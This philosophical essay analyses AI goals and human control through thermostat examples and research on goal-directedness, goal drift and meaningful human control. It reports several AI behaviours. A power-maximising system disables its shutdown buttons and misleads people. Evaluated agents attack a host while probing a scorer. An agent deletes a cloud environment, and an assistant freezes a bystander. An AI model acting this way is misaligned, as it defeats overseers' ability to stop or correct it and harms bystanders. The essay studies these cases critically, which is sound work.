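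Whether holding 21 °C is a sub-goal of keeping complaints and bills low depends on what the device does when 21 °C stops serving that purpose. Suppose a new tenant moves in who likes 18 °C and complains every day. If the device soon settles at 18 °C, then 21 °C was only a means of avoiding complaints. But if the manufacturer has already switched off the learning, the device will keep holding 21 °C even though this leads to more complaints and higher bills. In that case, holding 21 °C does not seem to be a sub-goal of keeping both low.

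Popa's argument also relies on inferring what something pursues from why it exists. Sheepdogs exist because shepherds bred them for the shepherds' own purposes. But the dog itself wants to chase the sheep, and may want to even when the shepherd would rather it didn't.

Popa mainly wants to establish that people are responsible for what AI systems do. If the monitoring program fails a patient, she would hold its designers and programmers responsible, and possibly the doctors who thought it suitable for that patient. This is sensible, but it doesn't require the program's goals to be human ones. For example, the keeper of an escaped tiger may have to pay for the damage it does, even though the tiger's goals are its own.

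Popa's view is largely right as a description of current practice. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out the route. But they add that agency doesn't require this, since people and other animals revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans.

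### Goals of a machine's own

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats having goals as a matter of degree. In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if it aims for some state in many different situations and maintains that state when something disturbs it. "Aims for" means only that ascribing the goal helps us predict, understand or control what the system does. Bacteria have goals in this sense because they reliably avoid harmful substances. So does a chess program, whose moves we can sometimes predict by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. Dung denies that such goals exist only in an interpreter's mind, because the patterns in the behaviour are objective.

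The learning controller seems to qualify, since it returns the room to 21 °C after every disturbance. The old thermostat may qualify too, though it is so simple that one could predict its behaviour just as well from a wiring diagram.

A higher grade requires what psychologists call goal-directed rather than habitual control. A goal-directed system represents how good various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value. A habitual system has learned only which actions tend to work in which situations. If the price of gas tripled overnight, a goal-directed controller could turn the heating down as soon as somebody entered the new price, while a habitual one would carry on as before until a run of large bills had changed its habits.

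Dung also counts a system as highly autonomous only if it can develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it, as cats acquire new preferences during their lives. The goal of 21 °C seems to be a modest example of such a goal. Popa would call it a sub-goal, but the two views don't necessarily conflict. Popa asks where a machine's goals came from, while Dung asks what the machine is like now. To find out what a machine controls, we need to know how it would respond to an open window or a hard frost. That depends on what the machine is like now, so Dung's question is more useful for understanding control.

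A system with goals may also cause outcomes that aren't among them, as the sniper does when he alerts the enemy. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for distinguishing intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

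They apply the test to an algorithm that recommends videos. It scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches this preference or is addictive. We can check what the algorithm is aiming at when it shows addictive videos by comparing this policy with one of always showing drama:

1. With addictive videos, the user always watches, so the average score is 1.
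2. With drama every time, only users who prefer drama watch, so the average score is 0.5.
3. Now suppose that users who prefer comedy were guaranteed to watch whatever appeared. Showing drama every time would then score 1 as well.
4. So the algorithm's reason for choosing addictive videos over drama was to get the comedy lovers to watch, and it intended that outcome.

Comparing addictive videos with comedy gives the same result for people who prefer drama. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The algorithm scores a point for each of them, but it doesn't intend them to watch, because they would have counted as watching whatever it showed. So an outcome can be exactly what a system is built to achieve even though the system didn't intend it on that occasion. The outcome is due to luck, as it is when sunshine keeps the flat at 19 °C after the boiler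 breaks down.

The result also depends on which alternative policies we consider. If the algorithm can tell what each user likes, it could show everybody their favourite type of video and score 1 without any guarantees. Showing addictive videos has no advantage over that policy, so the test doesn't identify anything the algorithm was trying to achieve by choosing them. Ward and colleagues' formal definition therefore includes a set of alternative policies, which somebody has to choose.

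This version of the test requires knowing what the agent believes and values. For machines that are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues have a second version based only on behaviour, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. They use it on a program other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later placed it directly in front of the program's character, the character still ran to the end, so the program did not intend to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin nearby, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin.

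The first program is the clearest case of a machine whose goal isn't a sub-goal of its designers' goals. The designers wanted it to get the coin, but it headed for the end of the level even when that meant missing the coin. It also shows why control depends on the goal one has in mind. The program had a lot of control over reaching the end of the level and much less over getting the coin, although nobody could have told the difference at any point in its training.

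One weakness of the behavioural test is that it includes too much. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts to changed circumstances. If somebody guaranteed that the flat would stay at 19 °C, the old thermostat would leave the boiler off, so it intends to keep the flat at 19 °C by the standard they apply to game-playing programs. They reply that the test is more suitable the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

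The test can also mislead when we describe the guarantee to a language model in words. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack. GPT-4 told the person to call the emergency services and not treat themselves. When the question mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so the test implies that it had intended to get an ambulance there, which is plausible. But GPT-4 also translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. A better explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about, so it changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

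### How far language models pursue a goal

A language model doesn't need a fixed goal like keeping a room at 21 °C, because its user can give it a new one in every conversation. Researchers have begun to measure whether it then works towards that goal, and for how long. Failure alone doesn't show that the model isn't working towards the goal, since it may lack the ability to succeed.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

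goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since overtaken, on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, but every measurement contained some random error. The researchers estimated the model's measuring skill from a separate task in which it only had to find the height of one block. For example, picking blocks at random might give a tower of 15 cm on average, while a model with this measuring skill could manage 17 cm. If the model actually manages 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain, so its score is 0.75.

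Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

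In Shepherd's terms, such a model has control that it doesn't fully exercise. The cause may be a competing goal, as with Jim's fondness for stout. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt, and that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A model could therefore score badly at building towers because it was trying to keep its answers short.

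Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked directly for signs of a competing goal. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small mazes towards a goal square, one step at a time. It did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

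The researchers then removed the door but left the key, and the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It rarely made a wrong move, but 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

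These results might show a weak goal of collecting keys, or just a sensible habit. The prompt had explained what keys were for, and in most games a key is there because the player will need it. Behaviour alone can't easily settle this, which is part of Arghal and colleagues' case for also looking inside the model. They trained other programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered some of its planned moves and a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves mostly made sense given that map. So a model that takes a wrong turning may be pursuing the right goal with a poor map, and someone who saw only the wrong turning might conclude that it had some other goal.

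A model can also begin with the goal it was given and later lose it. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of this "goal drift" in conversations of more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes), where different objectives required incompatible actions. All the models tended to drift, some much more than others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most recent models were harder to distract. When told to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund in a simulated stock market, they largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, they often continued its drift and did not return to the original goal.

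A model that inherits goal drift from another model may still be competent at what it is now doing. If we judge it by the profits it was told to make, it has lost control of the fund, but it may have plenty of control if we judge it by its new goal. By that standard, its users have lost control over the model.

### Which goal is it?

All these measurements compare a system's behaviour with a goal that somebody has already specified. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective answer to which goal a system really has. Their example is a mouse running through a maze towards some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. The same run fits all of these goals, and adding more detail produces more candidates. They conclude that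 a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits the system.

They also show that a popular kind of measure breaks down when the mouse can't affect the result. The measure is how well we can predict behaviour by assuming the system is doing its best to reach the goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is as good as any other, so a mouse wandering at random is doing as well as it could. The same is true if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that will swallow the mouse wherever it goes. Both are versions of the sunrise problem, and requiring that the mouse be able to affect the result would solve them.

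The problem of detail is more serious. We can reduce it with experiments, such as swapping the cheese for a different piece or delaying the meal, much as the CoinRun study moved the coin. But no number of experiments will rule out every alternative. The learning controller could be aiming at 21 °C in the room or at a reading of 21 °C on its sensor. When the tenant tries her trick with the wet cloth, the device still controls the reading but loses some control over the room.

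The choice between such descriptions also matters outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, not getting the answers wouldn't show that they lacked control over what they were trying to do.

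Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts are most serious for actual-goal accounts of control, because applying those accounts requires knowing which goal the machine has. They are much less serious for the claim that the device controls the temperature relative to the goal of 21 °C, which anyone can check with a thermometer. Possible-goal accounts don't require identifying the machine's present goal either, but they do require specifying which other goals it could come to have. This is fairly easy for a language model, since a user can type in a new goal. The learning controller might have to learn a different goal from another winter of complaints.

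### Does a machine's success give anyone a reason?

Suppose the tenant goes on holiday in January and leaves a window open. The controller runs the boiler at full power but can't get the room above 18 °C. A neighbour with a key could shut the window. Leaving aside burglars, frozen pipes and wasted gas, does the controller's failure to reach 21 °C give him any reason to do so?

One answer is that a machine's success matters only because of the goals of the people who designed or use it. Popa's view that machines borrow their goals from people suggests this answer, though she writes about responsibility rather than reasons for action. This answer implies that the neighbour has no reason to shut the window. The device was supposed to keep bills and complaints low, and with nobody at home to complain, reaching 21 °C serves neither purpose. Once the tenant is back, there is a reason to help the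 device, because she will be warmer and complain less. The reason isn't very strong, since she would have preferred 22 °C and the landlord would rather have saved the gas.

This answer is compatible with nobody having chosen 21 °C, because a learned value can serve people's goals without being one of them. It may even be evidence of what they want. If the device tried every temperature from 17 to 24 °C and people complained least per pound spent on gas at 21 °C, that setting may be a better compromise than the landlord and tenant would have reached by arguing.

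The poisoner is more of a problem for the answer that a machine inherits reasons from its user. If he designs and uses a machine that measures arsenic into his aunt's tea, its success serves his goal perfectly. But that success gives nobody a reason to refill the machine unless his goal does, and most people would say his goal doesn't. So anyone who gives this answer has to add that only some human goals provide reasons, or else accept Schroeder's view that they all do, however weakly.

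Another answer also counts the machine's own interests, if it has any. Dung suggests that a better understanding of agency may help settle whether agency can contribute to the moral status of nonhuman beings, meaning whether they matter for their own sake. Many people would say that a machine has no interests unless it has experiences. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, though they admit that nobody understands conscious experience very well. If interests require experience, the heating controller almost certainly has none, and the neighbour has no reason to come over for its sake.

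Even if a thermostat set to 21 °C had interests, reaching that temperature might not be one of them. If the device somehow suffered whenever the room was colder than its target, a neighbour would have a reason to end its suffering, but he could do so either by shutting an open window or by changing the target to 18 °C. When a landlord trains a tenant to like a cold room, we suspect that he has wronged her. Resetting the thermostat seems harmless, which suggests that the neighbour's reason came from the suffering and that the goal of 21 °C contributed nothing. This might not be true of a more sophisticated machine that could think about its goals and objected to losing them, because it would be much more like the tenant.

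The last answer is that a machine's success gives nobody a reason, because its goal only sets a standard of success. By that standard the device does well at 20.9 °C and badly at 18 °C, just as a left-handed handshake is incorrect by the convention for handshakes. The tenant may have excellent reasons to keep the flat warm, such as her weak lungs, but they would be just as good if she heated it with a wood stove. This answer also covers the empty flat and the poisoner's machine without any additions.

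People take account of whether their machines are working because this affects what they can expect to happen. If a tenant knows that a device will keep her room at 21 °C, for example, she has a reason not to light a fire. She would have the same reason if a warm evening were forecast, because it depends on how warm the room will be, whether or not anything is aiming at that temperature.

Someone might reply that the machine itself acts for reasons, so its goal must be able to provide them. Dung discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Some learning systems represent which actions lead to which states and how valuable those states are, and choose accordingly. Butlin thinks that they therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung objects that this is only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons may also require the ability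 to think about one's reasons and to endorse or reject them. Even if Butlin is right, a fact that counts in favour of an action, given a goal, doesn't show that there is any reason to pursue the goal. For example, the aunt's symptoms count in favour of a smaller dose tomorrow, given that the poisoner wants to avoid suspicion, but they don't show that he has any reason to poison her.

The last answer seems right about the goal taken by itself. The first is a better guide to what people should usually do about their heating, because someone usually wants a warm flat and has good reason to. The second could become important if people build machines that have experiences.

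A learned goal isn't a very firm standard, though. Suppose the device holds 20 °C the following winter. It is failing if its goal is still 21 °C, but succeeding again if its goal has changed to 20 °C. We could check the old thermostat's goal by looking at the dial. This device has no dial and no specification that mentions a temperature, so whoever repairs it will have to ask what has happened to the gas bills and the complaints.

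## Human control when AI systems do the work

The landlord and the tenant may care less about the learning controller's goals than about whether they still get what they want. Chin and colleagues start from the same concern, pointing out that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry even after a great harvest. They conclude that control is mainly about how well people can do what they want to do, and that making other things obey is only one way to achieve this. On this view, people could keep control of what matters to them while machines do most of the work, but could also lose it without any machine disobeying them.

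### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably. Travelling faster than light isn't a plausible goal because it is physically impossible. Winning the lottery is possible, but nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Plausibility and reliability depend on the circumstances and on who sets the goal. For most of history, nobody could plausibly have planned to put a person on the moon, but by the mid-twentieth century the United States could.

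The definition includes setting goals because someone can have excellent means and still be unable to decide what to use them for. For example, a deadlocked parliament may be unable to agree on what the civil service should do, even if the civil service is efficient.

The definition becomes a test with two inputs, a goal g and a system s, where the system is whatever the goal-setter uses to reach the goal:

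f(g, s) = yes if g is plausible and s can reliably achieve it; otherwise no.

A person is in control of a particular goal if some system available to them has a high chance of achieving it. With the original locked thermostat, the landlord is in control of reaching both 19 °C and 22 °C because he has the key. The tenant is not in control of reaching 22 °C unless she knows the trick with the wet cloth. The landlord is in control even on the five days when the room is too cold, because his system still had a high chance of success. This avoids the odd implication of Kearns's definition that he lost control on those days.

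Chin and colleagues also give a test for being in control that doesn't refer to any particular goal. The person must only ever set plausible goals and use systems that can reliably achieve them. The same passage adds that being in control in this general sense implies being free to set goals, so the test is best read as covering goals a person could set as well as the ones they have. This makes it a possible-goal account. If the test covered only the goals people have, it would favor those who aim low. A tenant who has given up on the heating and resolves only to make a cup of tea each morning would be fully in control, while an ambitious friend who takes on one project too many would not.

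### Four requirements

Being in control has four requirements, according to Chin and colleagues, and people can lose control by failing any of them.

Being in control depends partly on the ability to set goals and change them. For example, a tourist driving to the airport hits heavy traffic. She can save most of her holiday, which is her larger goal, if she gives up the smaller goal of catching her original flight and books a later one. If she refuses to change her plan, she misses the flight and loses the whole trip.

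Another is a working control loop, which Chin and colleagues say consists of sensing, deciding and intervening. A lorry driver may fail to sense the road because the sun is in his eyes. He may see ice and decide not to slow down, or he may decide to stop and find that his brakes don't work.

The system also needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counteract any disturbance from its surroundings. The weak furnace in the textbook lacks it on the coldest day. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year also lacks it, however powerful its boiler. Chin and colleagues separate what a system could do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (effective variety). A boiler may be strong enough to heat a flat through a blizzard, but the flat will still get cold if the landlord has capped the boiler's output to save gas.

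Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays drivers a bonus for every barcode they scan at the right address. A driver who scans the barcode and keeps the parcel is in control of his own goals, but leaves the company without control of its deliveries. Two honest managers can cause a similar problem if one keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while the other keeps hiring to raise output.

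Capacity and alignment can conflict. Drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises but have more ways to work against the company. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", the idea that people may need to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. For example, a firm that wants its researchers to solve a hard problem may have to stop telling them how to do it.

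The four requirements overlap, so they are more useful for investigating failures than for classifying them. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One can say that the seal lacked the capacity to cope with the cold, but also that NASA's goal of launching often conflicted with its goal of launching safely, since engineers had warned about the seal.

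Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to who has it and at what level, and they use the Titanic as an example. If the iceberg had opened only four watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably still reached New York. The iceberg opened five, and the captain lost his ship and his life. Some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late, but kept control of their higher goals of staying alive and getting to America.

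### Losing control when no machine gains it

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to AI through disruption alone, without a machine taking control as it usually does in stories. Their examples include courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI and journals flooded with fake papers.

Suppose a court's staff can check 100 exhibits a week and have always received about 80. Then AI tools make forgery much easier, and the court receives 1,000 a week. Even if each forgery is easy to detect and the staff are as competent as before, they can no longer reliably establish which evidence is genuine. In Ashby's terms, the variety of the court's surroundings now exceeds the court's own. The AI tools haven't gained any control over the court's verdicts, though some litigants may have gained a little. In the similar case of journals, it is hard to see who benefits for long, because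 a publication is worth less once editors can't tell real papers from fake ones.

In another case described by Chin and colleagues, an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote an environment in Amazon's cloud computing service in December 2025. According to them, this caused a regional outage of more than 13 hours and took down dependent services. They add that if such a failure cut off communications, a government or a company's board might be unable to meet, and so unable to set goals. They also say the agent re-set some of Amazon's goals, which seems to overstate what happened. A fire in a data centre could cause the same outage, and nobody would say that the fire had set a goal. The case better supports their main claim, since people lost control without the agent gaining anything.

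### Control of the machine and control of the outcome

Many other definitions of losing control to AI concern oversight of the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues quote Somani and others, who in 2025 defined loss of control as happening when "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Chin and colleagues group the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with this definition, citing it for the idea of AI systems that operate outside human control.

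The two kinds of definition disagree about the flooded journals. Suppose every language model did what its user asked, and its developer could have switched it off at any time. Then oversight of the AI systems never failed, so a definition based on oversight implies that nobody lost control. But the editors can no longer do what they set out to do.

The definitions can also disagree the other way round. A library might use an AI agent to catalogue old books, and the agent might copy itself to a computer that the librarians can't reach and go on cataloguing there, accurately and harmlessly. The librarians would have lost oversight of the agent, but not control of the goal for which they used it, because they would still have an excellent catalogue. However, anyone who deploys an agent probably also wants to be able to stop it, and the librarians would have lost control of that goal. Chin and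 colleagues could therefore describe nearly every failure of oversight as a failure to achieve some goal, whereas the flooded journals don't fit the oversight definitions.

This flexibility means that the broader definition excludes very little. Chin and colleagues give the example of an airline's chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. If that is a loss of control, so is almost any fault in any product. They would reply that the airline lost control of some discounts and not of the airline. That is true, but a regulator deciding which AI systems to keep off the market needs a narrower definition. A developer can test whether its staff can stop a system, but can't easily test whether the system will leave courts and journals able to work. It therefore makes sense to keep both ideas and say which is meant, since people can lose control *of* an AI system or lose control of something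 else *because of* one.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a requirement meant to ensure that somebody answers for what an automated system does, and that the system acts on considerations that matter to people. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven divided it into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, explains the tracking condition as keeping track of all the relevant reasons, so that the system acts appropriately in its situation. The tracing condition requires that people can trace anything that goes wrong to a responsible person.

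Like Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, tracking depends on how behaviour responds to reasons. The learning controller in the flat responds to gas bills and complaints, which are only rough signs of people's reasons. If the tenant has weak lungs but never complains, the controller will let the room cool when gas is expensive. To that extent, it isn't tracking a reason that matters.

The requirement that a system track human reasons doesn't specify whose reasons count, a question that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took up. In the flat, the tenant wants to be warm tonight, the landlord wants low bills this winter, and the town may want everyone to use less gas in a cold spell. The controller can't serve all of them fully. It tracks human reasons whether it follows the tenant or ignores her and follows the landlord. So people can't judge whether the control is meaningful until they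 decide which people the machine should serve, and in what order.

Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) considered which reasons a system should track. The answer matters for the poisoner's arsenic machine, which responds perfectly to what he wants. The death is also easy to trace to him, so if tracking means responding to the user's actual motives, his machine is under meaningful human control.

Requiring the machine to track good reasons, such as the value of the aunt's life, would avoid this result, because the poisoner's machine would fail. But a machine that obeyed nobody and always did what was right would pass, although it is hard to see how any human would be controlling it. It seems the machine should both respond to what particular people decide and stay within limits that protect everyone else. Those limits are a standard for how control is used, not part of control itself, because the poisoner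 has complete control over the dose without them.

Kuilman doubts that designers can satisfy either condition as it stands. To satisfy the tracking condition, a designer would have to know in advance every detail, value and person that might be relevant, which would be possible only with infinite time in a calculable universe. He proposes letting people contest what a system treats as relevant throughout the system's life, so that they can correct what the designer missed. For example, the tenant could tell the controller's manufacturer that her silence doesn't mean she is warm enough.

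Contesting a system gets harder once people have built their lives around it. Kuilman compares this to a snowball that picks up snow as it rolls. His example is cars, which brought policies and institutions with them, so that a society would have to change a great deal to do without them. He suggests, among other things, limiting how many people may use a system, which would slow the growth of this dependence.

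The tracing condition has a different problem. People usually apply it by asking who caused the harm and who knew about the danger, but Kuilman argues that these questions work poorly when nobody could have known about the danger. Technology can also encourage people to act a certain way without forcing them. If the heating app shows the landlord a large green "eco" button that drops the flat to 14 °C, and he presses it without thinking, he caused the cold, but the designer made that mistake easy. Kuilman concludes that tracing needs norms about who ought to answer for what. The example of the unserviced boiler supports this conclusion, because the landlord's responsibility came from a duty of care and not from what he knew or wanted.

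### An AI system that keeps people's options open

A designer who can't tell which reasons are relevant might try to build a machine that works without that information. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that aims to increase people's power to reach many possible goals, without guessing which goals they have. In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns by interacting with them. Heitzig and Potham prefer not to infer people's goals because goals change and behaviour doesn't reveal them reliably.

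The system works with X, the sum inside the logarithm in their power formula, which is the effective number of goals that a person can choose among. It then has to combine the numbers for different people. At any one moment, Heitzig and Potham's recommended settings rank situations by the total

1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + 1/X₃ + …

with one term for each person, and a lower total is better. Suppose two tenants can each choose between two temperatures. The total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the system took away one tenant's choice in order to give the other a dial with 1,000 settings, the total would be 1 + 1/1,000, which is worse. No dial could make up for it, because the first tenant's term alone has already reached 1.

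This protects a person's last choice but allows trades between people who have many choices. If each tenant had ten settings, the system could take one from the first to give the second two more, because 1/9 + 1/12 is slightly less than 1/10 + 1/10.

The system would also favour better-scoring actions without always picking the one with the best score, which is what "soft" means in the title. Heitzig and Potham want this because their measure may miss something important about power, and a system that pursued a flawed measure as hard as it could might do great damage.

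They work out how such a system would behave in simple situations. It would label its buttons and keep its promises about what the buttons do, because people can reach more goals when they know what the machine will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In a small model where people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, it asks twice.

It would also limit the number of options it offers, because people make mistakes when they have too many. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best number as roughly

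k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits their goal, and ζ is the exponent in their power formula, again set at 2. With a β of 3, the best menu has about 19 options. By the same model, though, somebody choosing from 19 options would pick the one they wanted only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a menu of two. A tenant might well prefer a shorter menu on which she rarely went wrong. The measure gives a lot of credit for variety even after penalising unreliability.

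Heitzig and Potham also ran a small simulation in which a robot and a person moved around a grid, and a locked door kept the person out of part of it. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can produce helpful behaviour without guessing the person's goal, but the simulation had only one door and one person, so it didn't test what happens when people disagree.

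The more worrying results concern control over the system itself. Suppose it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It would generally disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. If it estimated that its help was very valuable, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another if the truth would make it harder for them to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, because the system produces them only when they increase people's total power.

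That defence depends on the system estimating its own usefulness correctly, and the buttons exist for when it doesn't. Pettit would add that if people keep their options only as long as the machine continues to help them, they have those options only with its permission. Heitzig and Potham suggest an adjustment that would help. The designers could make the system assume there is always a small chance it will start to act at random, or even to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

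### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant usually works for one person, not for everyone around them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the others. They simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal and got a new one whenever they reached it.

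The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's influence over the situation three steps later, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither took the bystander into account. The researchers then compared the bystander's influence when the assistant was trained with its influence when the assistant acted at random. The percentages in each row of the table are shares of 100 randomly generated grids in which the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant.

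| What the assistant could do | Aimed to increase the user's influence | Aimed to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row has the largest difference. The goal-inferring assistant learned to freeze the bystander repeatedly, perhaps because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The other assistant assumed the bystander would wander at random when it calculated the user's influence, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on both the assistant's objective and the layout. Greater ability didn't always increase the harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, so it may have had less need to get in the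 bystander's way.

The middling percentages are weaker evidence because Yang and colleagues count any fall in the bystander's influence, however small, so even an assistant with no systematic effect could produce falls in about half the grids by chance. The results also depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the bystander had less influence than with a random assistant, but no less than with no assistant. Whether this counts as taking control away from the bystander depends on whether the assistant owed the bystander any help.

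The 96 per cent figure is much harder to dismiss, and it can arise without hostility. Nobody told the assistant to hinder the bystander, just as nobody tells a manager's scheduling software to leave colleagues without meeting rooms.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. Among 106 grids in which the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did significantly worse at reaching goals. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that their method doesn't show whom to favour. A plain sum also lets a large gain in one person's influence outweigh the complete loss of another's, which Heitzig and Potham's formula was designed to prevent. In the flat, a conflict may be unavoidable because one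 room can't be at 19 and 22 °C at once.

### A heater that predicts every wish

Suppose the manufacturer offers the tenant a new heater that always keeps the room at the temperature she wants, without her having to ask. It has no dial, app or off switch, and nobody can reset it. The heater could do this in two ways, and whether she controls the temperature depends on which one it uses.

A mind-reading heater uses its owner's movements, skin temperature and expression to detect what temperature she wants, and adjusts the room to match. A pre-programmed heater detects nothing and follows a schedule based on its manufacturer's forecast of her wishes for the next ten years, which turns out to be right every day. The two heaters produce the same temperatures and please her equally. But if she had wanted 18 °C last Tuesday instead of 22 °C, the mind-reading heater would have provided it, while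 the pre-programmed one would still have heated the room to 22 °C.

Chin and colleagues' definition excludes the pre-programmed heater, because the room would have been at 22 °C last Tuesday whatever the tenant did or wanted. Chin and colleagues worry about AI systems whose goals people can't change, perhaps because replacing the system would cost too much or because it runs somewhere nobody can reach. They also say that being unable to change a goal needn't by itself be a loss of control, since a person can keep control over a goal they no longer want. The tenant's case is different because she never controlled the schedule, even though she never wants to change it.

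The mind-reading heater is harder to classify. Chin and colleagues treat a goal that someone reliably achieves through inaction as a foregone conclusion, and the tenant doesn't have to do anything. Choosing the heater would count as an action, as setting a thermostat does, but if it was there when she moved in, she has done nothing. Saying she lacks control for that reason seems too strict, because the temperature depends on her wishes either way. Kelley's example of the mind-reading doctor suggests that this dependence isn't enough when somebody else brings about the result. But unlike the doctor, who decides whether to tap your knee, the heater makes no such decision. Once the tenant knows how the heater works, she can set the temperature by deciding what she wants, much as she would by turning a dial.

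Suppose the user longs to be warm but also wants to use less gas, and hasn't decided between them. With a dial, she can decide by turning it or leaving it alone. The mind-reading heater can predict what she will want only if that is already settled. If it acts on her strongest craving, the room will be at 22 °C before she has had a chance to resist. She would then have control over the temperature relative to her cravings, but much less relative to her considered plans.

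| | Mind-reading heater | Pre-programmed heater |
|---|---|---|
| Can she set and achieve goals for the temperature? | yes, if she knows how it works | no |
| Does it respond to her wishes? | yes | no, it only matches them |
| Her power over eleven possible temperatures | 3.46 bits | 0 bits |
| Can anyone correct or stop it? | no | no |

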